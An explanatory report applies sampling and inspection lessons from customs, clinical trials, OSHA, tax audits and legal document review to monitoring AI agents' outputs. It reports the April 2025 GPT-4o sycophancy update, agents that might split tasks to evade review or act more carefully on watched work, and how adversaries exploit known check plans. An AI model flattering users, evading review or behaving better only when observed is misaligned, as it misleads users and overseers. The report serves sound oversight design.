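Inspecting containers with high risk scores shows how often they hold contraband, but not how much contraband travels in containers with low scores. Suppose that 5% of 116,000 high-risk shipments contain contraband, compared with 0.1% of the other 11.5 million. A high-risk shipment is then 50 times as likely to contain contraband, so the score is very informative. Inspecting every high-risk shipment would uncover up to 5,800 cases, but about 11,500 others, two-thirds of the total, would go unnoticed.

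A random sample of 10,000 low-risk shipments would include about ten of those cases. Ten would be enough to reveal that much of the contraband was in the low-risk group, and officers could study them to improve the rules.

If one of the 11.5 million low-risk shipments contained a nuclear weapon, the same sample would have less than a 0.1% chance of including it. Random checks therefore have to test the score on more common contraband. This test is imperfect because customs scores terrorism risk with a separate set of rules, and rules that predict drugs well might predict weapons poorly. Planting harmless test shipments would be a more direct test, if they resembled what a real attacker would send.

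Customs was slow to use random checks for this purpose. In 2004, GAO reported that the agency had not fully implemented a process for examining random containers to test its targeting. Two years later, GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* reported that customs was still only planning to compare the results of its random inspections with those of the targeting system. GAO concluded that the agency lacked key controls to provide reasonable assurance that the targeting worked.

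After another critical report in 2012, customs adopted a procedure for maintaining the rules. Since May 2015, staff have had to compare each proposed version with the current one, and to review the rules if they miss a performance target two quarters in a row. Grover says that customs also takes images of randomly selected containers, but doesn't say whether it uses them to test the risk score. In January 2025, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security still had not fully assessed how well its overall approach secures ships and cargo.

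### Vehicles and trains at land borders

Congress set a similar goal for land borders in the Securing America's Ports Act of 2021, which required customs to plan how to scan all incoming cars, commercial vehicles and rail freight by 2027. Officers used to scan mostly vehicles they had picked out after interviewing the driver. Customs is now installing imaging systems ahead of the interview booth, where they can scan every vehicle whose driver does not opt out.

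In February 2025, 52 of the 153 planned systems were fully operational, according to GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025).

| Vehicles at the southwest border | Scanned in fiscal 2020 | Scanned in fiscal 2024 | Projected capacity with the planned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 2% | 8% | Up to 40% |
| Commercial | 16% | 27% | Up to 70% |

Rail is much closer to full coverage. Existing systems scan about 99% of incoming rail cargo, partly because a whole train can roll slowly through one machine.

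Customs estimated that scanning all road and rail traffic at both land borders would take 434 new systems (cited in Benedict 2026, *Border Security*). As of February 2025, it did not expect to finish installing even the 153 systems until December 2029. Its plan also left out nine southwest crossings that carry almost 40% of that border's passenger vehicles. The busiest of these do not have enough room in front of the booths for the machines.

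Buying more machines has not always led to more scanning. At all four regional offices GAO visited, officials said they sometimes had too few staff to make full use of the new systems. At one crossing, some commercial vehicle scanners were not in use during GAO's visit because the officers who were needed to review the images had not arrived.

Customs reports that more than 90% of its drug seizures in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 came from scanning about 2% of passenger vehicles, which officers had sent for closer inspection. This is weaker evidence for targeting than it appears, because customs can seize drugs only where it looks, and the figure doesn't measure the amount of drugs in the other 98%.

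The new scanners do find some drugs that targeting would probably miss. In Calexico, California, an officer noticed something odd in the scan of a vehicle in a lane for trusted travellers, whom customs considers low-risk. A search found about 200 pounds of methamphetamine.

Such finds are rare compared with the number of follow-up inspections. In fiscal year 2024, officers sent about 43,000 vehicles for further inspection because of scans taken ahead of the booths. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the systems contributed to 82 seizures. The two periods only partly overlap, so the ratio of about one seizure for every 500 vehicles sent for inspection is a rough estimate.

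In 2015, Customs set a requirement to inspect 100% of high-risk commercial vehicles and containers. Ten years later, it had not clearly defined "high-risk" or reported any results against this requirement, and officials told GAO they did not know how the agency had originally meant to measure it. Without a fixed definition, an agency can reach 100% by rating fewer vehicles high-risk. Customs has agreed to define the requirement and report on it.

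### Applying the lessons to AI outputs

Checking an AI output by machine is far cheaper and easier than scanning a container. Each scanning lane costs millions of dollars, each container takes three to five minutes to scan, and a foreign port has to cooperate. A company can run an automated monitor on all of its own agents' transcripts without anyone else's permission. It can also store the transcripts and check them again when it has a better monitor.

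But human follow-up is still expensive. In the payment example, suppose an automated check costs one cent, catches half of the wrong payments and flags 1% of the correct ones. A person then reviews each flagged payment for $20 and fixes 80% of the errors. For a $50 payment, this prevents an average loss of 40 cents and costs about 41 cents, nearly all of it for human review. For a $2,000 payment, it prevents an average loss of $16 at the same cost. The net gain of $15.59 per payment is larger than the $12 from having a person review every $2,000 payment.

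A monitor that checks every transcript will still miss any kind of error it never recognises, so humans still need to review a minimum share of the outputs it clears, chosen at random. Random checks should work better for AI than for customs, because ordinary AI errors are common enough for a sample of a few hundred outputs to include some. Rare catastrophic errors would be as hard to find by random sampling as weapons hidden in shipping containers.

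AI agents also leave less time for a decision. Customs receives most of its data at least a day before loading, and officers can investigate further while the ship is at sea. An agent may delete a database seconds after deciding to, so a company that wants a person to review the deletion first has to make the agent wait.

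## Field tests of risk-based inspection in medicine, workplaces and tax

Errors in clinical trials, injuries at work and underpaid taxes are common enough that researchers have been able to check whether risk indicators identify where these problems occur. Customs cannot test its risk score for nuclear weapons this way because smuggled weapons are too rare.

### Warning signs at hospitals in cancer trials

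A large clinical trial recruits patients at many hospitals, called sites. The organisers send monitors to check consent forms and compare the reported data with medical records. Checking everything is expensive, so under *risk-based monitoring* they concentrate on the sites and data where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. In one version, triggered monitoring, they review incoming data centrally and visit the sites that set off the most warning indicators, or triggers.

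Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested this method on three cancer trials in a study called TEMPER. The trials had 38 triggers between them. A trigger might fire if more than 1% of a site's data fields were missing or queried. Diaz-Montana, Cragg and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites*, describe the software, which scored each site by adding up the triggers that had fired there. The trial teams usually chose the highest-scoring sites to visit. The software then matched each one with a low-scoring site that had recruited a similar number of patients over a similar period.

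Monitors visited 42 pairs of sites and planned the same checks at both sites in each pair. A committee reviewed the serious findings without knowing which kind of site they came from. A "critical" finding could seriously affect patients' rights or safety, or cast doubt on key data, while a "major" finding was less serious. Problems counted only if the organisers did not already know about them.

| Type of finding | High-scoring sites with at least one | Low-scoring sites with at least one |
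|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 88% | 81% |
| Major or critical, leaving out repeat consent | 86% | 60% |
| Major or critical, leaving out all consent | 69% | 45% |
| Critical | 36% | 19% |

The difference in the main comparison, in the top row, is seven percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A team that visited only the high-scoring sites would have missed serious problems at four-fifths of the low-scoring ones.

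The triggers predicted other problems better than they predicted lapses in repeat consent, which patients give when the organisers have new information, for instance about side effects. These lapses made up 162 of the 312 serious findings and were common at both kinds of site. Without them, the difference between the two kinds of site was 26 points and statistically significant. The committee had recommended this comparison before the first analysis, so the researchers did not pick it for its result.

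Many of the triggers could not have separated good sites from bad ones. Ten of the 38 fired in less than 0.5% of assessments, while one fired in more than three-quarters. Only three showed a modest link with serious findings: slow answers to data queries, departures from the trial's rules, and a general concern among the trial team. When the researchers excluded findings about consent, the sites with the most patients were no more likely than others to have serious findings.

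TEMPER probably also overstates the advantage of triggers over random visits, because its comparison sites had unusually low scores, whereas random visits would include some high-scoring sites.

Prevention and central checks may be a better remedy than better triggers. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, concluded that organisers could in theory have prevented or centrally detected 306 of the 312 serious findings without a visit. Having each site keep a log of repeat consent would address 163 of them. This is a best case based on expert judgement, and it ignores the cost of running so many central checks.

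### Fewer checks with the same result

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. The study was cluster-randomised, so all patients at a site were in the same group.

With extensive monitoring, monitors checked every patient's data. With risk-adapted monitoring, how much they checked depended on the trial's risk rating and on what they had found at the site. In a medium-risk trial, a site with noticeable problems generally received at least three visits a year, and monitors checked key data for at least half of its patients. A site without such problems generally received at least one visit a year, with checks on at least a fifth of its patients. This minimum works like a floor rate.

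Independent auditors later examined the records of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major violation for 64.2% of patients at extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at sites with risk-adapted monitoring. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the effect of risk-adapted monitoring was −0.04 on a log-odds scale (95% confidence interval −0.40 to 0.33), where negative numbers mean fewer violations with risk-adapted monitoring. The researchers had decided in advance to call risk-adapted monitoring "non-inferior" if the whole interval lay below 0.60, which it did.

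That margin was generous. It would allow violations to rise from 7% to 12% of patients, the example the researchers had planned around, but also from 50% to about 65%. The result was more precise than the margin required. It implies that extensive monitoring, in which monitors spent 2.7 times as long on site, could reduce the violation rate by at most 8.2 percentage points.

ADAMON does not show that the risk ratings led to checks in the right places, because it had no group with equally few checks chosen at random. The extra checks may have achieved little wherever monitors made them. Monitors did get individual errors corrected, since auditors no longer found 298 of the 432 consent problems that monitors had reported. But the researchers saw no sign that either kind of monitoring prevented new errors. The violation rate ranged from 18% to 99% across trials, which the researchers attribute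 partly to complicated trial rules.

Extensive monitoring may also have an advantage that the main result doesn't show. Sites had to report serious medical events promptly, and auditors counted both late and missing reports as major violations, even though a late report is much better than none. Of these faulty reports, 18% were missing under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under risk-adapted monitoring. The study also excluded high-risk trials, so its result may not apply where errors would matter most.

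A high risk rating does not always predict more errors. Von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017), in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, examined 43 studies monitored under the ADAMON rules. The studies rated high-risk had fewer problems than the others, perhaps because stricter regulation led to better planning. People may also take more care when the stakes are high. The ratings may still be sound, since they partly reflect how much harm a treatment could do.

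### Where a workplace inspection prevents most injuries

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners can visit less than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces they oversee. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated how many injuries OSHA's inspections prevent, a more direct measure of harm than the rule violations in TEMPER and ADAMON.

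From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that listed for inspection the workplaces with the highest injury rates two years earlier. Local offices often had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on their list, so software chose some at random. The workplaces not chosen were similarly dangerous, so the difference in later injuries between the two groups shows the effect of inspection. Johnson and colleagues estimate that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 injuries serious enough to cause days away from work over five years, a reduction of 9%.

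The size of this effect is uncertain. Within about four years, OSHA inspected 28% of the workplaces that the software had passed over, compared with 78% of those chosen. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by only about 3.5%, and the 9% is an estimate for actual inspections. An earlier analysis that followed the researchers' original plan put the effect of an inspection at 4%, or 0.8 injuries. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, calls that result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". A separate study of the programme, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), found no statistically significant effects.

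Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had inspected the same number of workplaces but chosen them differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

| Workplaces to inspect | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
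| Largest predicted benefit from inspection | 2.2 times |

The simplest rule provides most of the gain. A workplace's injury rate can be high for one year by chance, but four bad years suggest a lasting problem. The predictions are also of the number of injuries, whereas OSHA ranked workplaces by their rate per worker. If an inspection reduces injuries by the same percentage everywhere, it prevents more of them at a large workplace.

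Inspecting the riskiest workplace does not always prevent the most injuries. Suppose one factory is predicted to have 100 injuries, and an inspection would prevent two of them because the work is dangerous even when managers follow the rules. Another is predicted to have 40, and an inspection would prevent eight. An inspector who ranks factories by predicted injuries would visit the first, although inspecting the second would prevent four times as many. The expected value of information likewise depends on what a review would change, not on risk alone.

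In practice, the two rankings performed about equally well. In a further test on the lists for 2007 to 2010, targeting by predicted injuries did slightly better, although the difference could be due to chance. Predicted benefit is the better target in principle, but it is harder to estimate. Johnson and colleagues could compare their injury predictions with actual injuries at uninspected workplaces, and the predictions explained about two-thirds of the variation. They could not check their benefit predictions because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. A good estimate of risk can therefore be as useful as a rough estimate of benefit.

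OSHA has since changed its rules and now selects workplaces for inspection if they had high injury rates in the latest data or rising rates over three years (Claims Journal, 2025). It also selects some that reported suspiciously few injuries or sent no report, which helps it find dangerous workplaces that its data would not reveal.

### Recovering tax and measuring underpayment

Tax authorities want both to catch underpayment and to measure it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate total underpayment, and chooses other returns by risk to recover money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

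The researchers ran simulations on random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew the underpayment on every return. For each year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, takes some of the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and sorts the rest into strata by prediction. It then samples at random within each stratum, giving higher strata a larger share of the audits. The inclusion probabilities are known, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives an unbiased estimate of underpayment.

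| Method | Underpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% |
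| Adaptive bin sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% |

All the targeted methods found more than three times as much money as random audits, and the differences among the targeted methods were within the margin of error. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most, but it gave a biased estimate of underpayment, using a statistical model trained mostly on returns that looked suspicious. Adaptive bin sampling removed nearly all of the bias at a cost of about 5% of the revenue, but its estimates varied much more.

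The last column combines bias and random error. By this measure, the mixture of 90% targeted and 10% random audits was the most accurate. It beat even a fully random sample, probably because its model reused information from earlier years. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. Averaging over several years reduces random error but does not remove bias. A company might prefer the mixture for a rough warning about its AI agent, but might need the unbiased method if it has to prove an error rate to a regulator.

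The researchers also tried favouring returns whose underpayment was hard to predict. This led to more audits of high earners but no more revenue. Underpayment among high earners varies widely, so an uncertain prediction did not necessarily mean an audit would find more underpayment.

### Similar tests for AI outputs

A company can test its risk score much as TEMPER tested triggers, by having reviewers check outputs with high and low scores without telling them which are which. TEMPER's 42 pairs were enough to detect a difference of about 30 percentage points. To distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 2% with the same reliability, reviewers would need to check about 1,140 outputs in each group. At $20 a review, this would cost about $46,000.

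A company can also copy OSHA's lottery. If a monitor flags more outputs than staff can check, the company can pick at random which flagged outputs to review, then compare the harm that follows in the reviewed and unreviewed groups. This would measure how much harm review prevents, which a count of errors found cannot do. Randomising is easier for a company than for a regulator, and much of the harm from AI errors may show up within weeks instead of years.

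The comparison with inspections is weaker in other ways. An inspection can make a workplace safer for years because managers change how they run it. Reviewing one AI output corrects only that output unless someone also changes the agent or its instructions, which may prevent the same error in thousands of later outputs. The closest equivalent to a workplace is therefore a whole agent or workflow. But a workplace usually changes slowly enough for four years of injury data to be informative, while a company may replace the model behind an agent several times in one year.

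These studies also relied on problems being frequent. The workplaces on OSHA's lists that the software did not choose averaged more than four serious injuries a year. Serious AI incidents can be too rare for such a study, as they were among the code changes that RADAR approved.

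## Harm that adds up from low-stakes outputs

Minor errors are common enough to study and can together do serious harm, but a sampling plan weighted by stakes selects few of them because each one does so little harm by itself.

| How the harm adds up | Example |
|---|---|
| Many unrelated errors | An agent makes 180 different $50 mistakes in a week |
| One flaw that repeats | The same model flatters millions of users |
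| Slow drift | Each new version is slightly worse than the last |
| A large action in small steps | Thousands of single clicks amount to advertising fraud |

### Small payments

In the payment example, monetary unit sampling selects about six of the 9,000 small payments each week. If a flaw affected all of them, staff would discover it in the first one they checked. If it affected 2% of them, six checks would have a 1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 11%, chance of including a wrong payment, but the 180 wrong payments would cost $9,000 a week, or $468,000 a year.

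Reviewers need 149 random checks for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment. If they recognise only 80% of errors, they would need 186 for the same chance of catching one. At $20 each, 149 checks cost $2,980, a third of what the flaw costs in a week.

Whether those checks are worthwhile depends on whether the errors share a cause. If they all come from the agent misreading one invoice format, finding one error lets staff correct the agent and prevent nearly all of next year's loss. If the 180 errors are unrelated, staff who find one can correct only that $50 payment. Beyond that, they can only measure the error rate and decide whether a better agent or an automated check would cost less than the $9,000 lost each week.

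A week with this flaw would normally pass the audit, and it should, because $9,000 is far below the $220,500 that staff have decided to tolerate. But a limit that applies to each week separately would allow up to $11.5 million a year.

Staff can learn much more by pooling the weekly samples. Over a year, monetary unit sampling would select about 318 small payments. On average, about six would be wrong, and the chance that none would be is less than 0.2%. Each wrong payment would add $73,500 to the estimated loss, bringing it close to the true $468,000. This works only if the flaw persists and staff record every $50 error instead of dismissing it. Even then, the first error would take about eight weeks to appear, on average.

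### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault in one widely used model reaches everyone who uses it, whereas thousands of human advisers have different faults. In April 2025, an update to GPT‑4o made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Excessive praise for a poem does little harm. But the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI did not estimate the harm. If one in 100,000 of the 500 million weekly users had made a serious mistake as a result, 5,000 people would have done so, and a random sample of 200 users would have had a 0.2% chance of including any of them.

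OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

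| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

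The programmer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the testers. A larger trial would probably not have helped. The conversations OpenAI sampled already contained the flaw, but the company measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery improves that measure.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Based on what it had seen by Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

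### Slow drift

The GPT-4o update changed the model abruptly enough for people to notice within days. Gradual change is harder to see, because each version behaves much like the one before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. A single goblin is not an error, so a reviewer reading one such answer would have had no reason to object.

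OpenAI identified its models' habit of mentioning goblins by counting words. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, staff looked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. This did not seem alarming at the time, but after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, staff checked which responses contained the word. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate nearly 80 times that of all other responses. Training for the personality had rewarded creature metaphors, and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI withdrew it in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and developed the same habit.

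Staff could count goblins because they knew which word to look for. No single keyword would reveal a gradual increase in bad medical reassurance.

An organisation can also miss drift if it compares each version only with its predecessor. Suppose ten updates each raise the error rate on small payments by half a percentage point, taking it from 2% to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 2% to 2.5%, staff would need to check about 13,800 payments from each version. To have the same chance of detecting the whole rise, they would need to check only about 270 each from the original and latest versions. They should therefore keep the original results as a fixed baseline.

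Apparent drift is sometimes the result of a few large errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to edit documents and then reverse each edit, so a perfect model would have returned the original documents. After ten rounds, the three best models, all from early 2026, had corrupted or lost an average of 25% of the content.

The average declined smoothly, but individual documents often stayed nearly intact for several rounds and then lost 10% or more in a single round. These large failures caused 81% to 86% of the damage by the three best models. If someone had caught and repaired all of them, only about 4% of the content would have been damaged. So for this kind of work, comparing the document before and after each edit would be more useful than looking for gradual decline. Models that started well could also finish badly.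 GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round but finished at 48% and 64%.

### Large actions in small steps

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A monitor that rates each click separately cannot tell which. An agent may also split up a task for ordinary reasons, as when it deletes 40,000 files in batches of 100, or to evade review.

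Monetary unit sampling is better than a threshold at catching harm that adds up from small payments. Suppose the agent pays a fraudulent $100,000 invoice in 2,000 instalments of $50. A rule to review every payment above $10,000 would miss them all. The sampling points are $73,500 apart and the instalments total $100,000, so at least one point must fall among the instalments if they are next to each other in the list. The reviewer would then see an ordinary-looking $50 payment, and would have to look at other payments to the same recipient to recognise the fraud.

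*CASEL*'s risk budget, which kept a running total of risk, backfired because it used up checks on harmless actions late in a run. A running total may work better as a reason to review the whole group of outputs. For example, software could add up the payments to each new supplier and alert staff when the sum passes $10,000.

### Christiano's argument about low stakes

Some small errors may be tolerable if developers keep correcting the system. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little. In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

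In such a situation, developers do not have to anticipate every difficult case. When circumstances change, the system may perform badly for a while, but training on the new cases corrects it before the total damage becomes large. Christiano's target is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to the order of

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

where *ρ* is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The shortfall grows only with the square root of *T*, so after four times as many decisions, the average shortfall per decision is half as large. Mathematicians have proved this kind of limit for simple (convex) training problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but does not prove it.

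The product *ρk* is the most damage the system can do before retraining. If the payment agent makes 9,000 payments of $50 a week and its developers retrain it every four weeks, *k* is 36,000 and *ρk* is $1.8 million. With weekly retraining, *ρk* is $450,000. Small payments are therefore not automatically low-stakes in Christiano's sense. A model with hundreds of millions of users makes very many decisions before anyone can retrain it.

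Christiano proposes the low-stakes case as a simpler problem to solve first, and does not claim that real AI systems meet its conditions. The case excludes systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. He also warns that if people cannot understand what AI is doing, their situation could deteriorate through many tiny changes.

His argument that training will correct the errors also assumes a training signal that measures how good each decision is. In practice, someone has to notice the errors the signal misses. The GPT-4o case partly supports him, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and could reverse the update. But users' ratings were part of the training signal and probably made the problem worse, so more training on those ratings could have made the model even more flattering. Training also spread the goblins, because responses that contained them could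 become examples for later training. In both cases, the correction depended on people noticing something the reward did not penalise.

### Minimum checks on small items

A floor rate of 1% on the small payments means 90 checks a week, which have an 84% chance of including at least one of the 180 wrong payments. Over two weeks, the chance rises to 97%. If the budget is fixed at 200 checks, those 90 must be taken from the $2,000 payments, where they would have prevented about $2,900 in losses each week. Staff might accept that loss for a few weeks after each change to the agent and then lower the rate.

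A minimum number of checks makes more sense than a minimum percentage for finding a repeated flaw. If 2% of payments are wrong, about 149 checks give staff a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the agent makes 9,000 payments or nine million. A 1% minimum would require 90,000 checks in the second case. Rarer flaws take more checks to find, and if only 0.1% of payments are wrong, staff need about 3,000 for the same chance.

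### Rating the batch instead of the output

Staff can also estimate the stakes of whatever produces the outputs, such as a set of instructions or a new version of the model. A change to how the agent handles small payments affects $450,000 a week, or $5.85 million over 13 weeks. If staff applied monetary unit sampling to a list of changes to the agent and the money each one affects, this change would certainly be selected, even though each payment has less than a 0.1% chance of being selected on its own.

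The break-even rule then supports a much more thorough review. Suppose that 1% of such changes introduce a flaw that would cost $9,000 a week for a year. The expected loss from each change is $4,680. A review that catches 80% of these flaws is worth up to about $3,700, the cost of 187 ordinary reviews.

Meta already does something similar when its staff approve a fixed rule for automatic code changes instead of reading every change. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small". It committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems such as deception, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

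These reviews delay improvements, and reviewers have to predict how a change will behave in situations they have not seen. They also have to test changes together, since each part of the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own.

### Reviewing groups of similar outputs

Grouping outputs can reduce the number of checks needed to find a flaw if it affects one group much more than the others. Suppose the 9,000 small payments come from 50 invoice formats, 180 from each, and the agent gets every payment in one format wrong. Checking one payment from each format takes 50 checks and is certain to include a wrong one. If the 180 wrong payments were instead spread at random across the formats, the same 50 checks would have a 64% chance of including one.

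Software has to find the groups when the outputs are conversations. Anthropic's system Clio clusters similar conversations from many users, and the paper *Clio* (2024) describes how the system helped the company detect coordinated misuse that was not visible in any single conversation.

Sumers and colleagues built a system that usually examines one user at a time. An AI model writes a short summary of each interaction, then combines up to hundreds of summaries into a report on the user's overall activity that cites typical interactions. If the report looks worrying, a person reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Reviewing a user's activity as a whole could reveal a click farm, which would not be evident from any single click. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically listed as a harm.

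Staff rated 96% of the short summaries as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough. The reports are harder to evaluate because they draw broader conclusions. If the first summary leaves out an important detail, the report will not contain it either. A click farm spread over many accounts could escape reports on single users, which is one reason to use clustering as well. Both methods require a model to process a lot of text, and the summaries may contain private information, so Anthropic restricts access to them as it does to the original conversations.

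### Checking what review left out

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for the ones it must hand over. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read those at the top. Lawyers often estimate what they have missed with an *elusion test*. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in this work, defines the test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. A company could likewise sample the AI outputs that a monitor has cleared to estimate what the monitor missed.

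The test can be badly misleading if the lawyers also made mistakes in the documents they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example.

| Group of documents | Number | Share relevant in a sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked as relevant | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked as irrelevant | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
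| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

An elusion test samples only the unread documents and assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct. It would suggest that the reviewers found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. Samples from all three groups show that they found 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%.

The law firm Redgrave LLP found a similar gap in a 2026 study of about 45,000 real documents. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron reports that the elusion test indicated a team of 24 reviewers had found 100% of the relevant documents, but a random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. The reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, and an elusion test never samples those. The 64% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points because the random sample contained only 73 relevant documents. The expert who judged that sample also changed his mind about ten other documents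 after he saw an AI's reasoning.

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the elusion test during a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurer, comparing its estimates with an independent reviewer's blind check of samples from every group. The test's estimate of the share of relevant documents found was 16 to 36 percentage points too high in five of six categories and 14 points too low in the sixth.

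The result also depended heavily on who read the sample. In one category, the review had found 91% of the relevant documents according to the original reviewer's reading of the sample, but only 40% according to an independent reviewer's. Original reviewers often know that the sample is supposed to contain no relevant documents, which may make them less likely to notice any. Two of the researchers had developed a competing review tool, but that would not explain the gap between the two readings.

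*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) proposes building blind checks into the review itself. US courts have also begun to ask for more than an elusion test. ACEDS reports that judges rejected plans to rely on that test alone in lawsuits over assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices.

For AI work, staff should therefore sample outputs that people approved and outputs that a monitor cleared, and mix both with flagged outputs so that reviewers cannot tell which are which. This leaves less time for flagged outputs, and many errors could remain even if the sample contains none. Suppose staff checked 2,395 cleared transcripts, a typical size for an elusion test, and found no errors. At 95% confidence, up to 0.125% of the cleared transcripts could still contain an error. Among 50 million transcripts, the low estimate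 of what Anthropic's agents produce in a week, that would be up to about 63,000 transcripts with errors.

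## When the source of errors can respond to the sampling plan

The sampling plans described so far assume that where errors occur does not depend on what staff check. Honest mistakes in small payments, for example, do not move elsewhere when staff start reviewing small payments. But a fraudster who knows the plan can choose a target that staff seldom check, and training can make an AI agent more careful with work that people review than with the rest.

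Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces them to arms control studies in the 1960s.

### Why inspectors should keep checking when violations are rare

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the transport company €1.50. Dodging the fare then costs more on average than paying it only if inspectors check more than 5% of passengers. But if everyone paid, the checks would bring in no fines, and the company could save money by stopping them. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare. At that rate of dodging, the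 fines just cover the cost of the checks.

In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus says the actual figures roughly matched the model's check rate. He suggests the shortfall arose partly because regular dodgers often recognised the inspectors first, so the checks were not purely random.

The company could instead announce a check rate slightly above 5% and keep to it even if nobody dodges. It would earn about the same per passenger, but anyone who did the calculation would pay. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*.

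The break-even rule, which compares the cost of a review with the loss it prevents, can mislead when errors are deliberate. If errors in a supplier's invoices have become rare, the reviews may be the reason, and errors may increase again if staff stop reviewing.

### Three items and one check

Suppose an attacker can corrupt one of three items, costing a company 100, 50 or 10 depending on the item. Staff have time to check one item, and checking the corrupted item always prevents the loss. The attacker knows each item's chance of being checked but not which one staff will pick.

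| Plan | Average loss if the attacker picks the 100 item | The 50 item | The 10 item | Average loss if errors strike at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check the largest | 0 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
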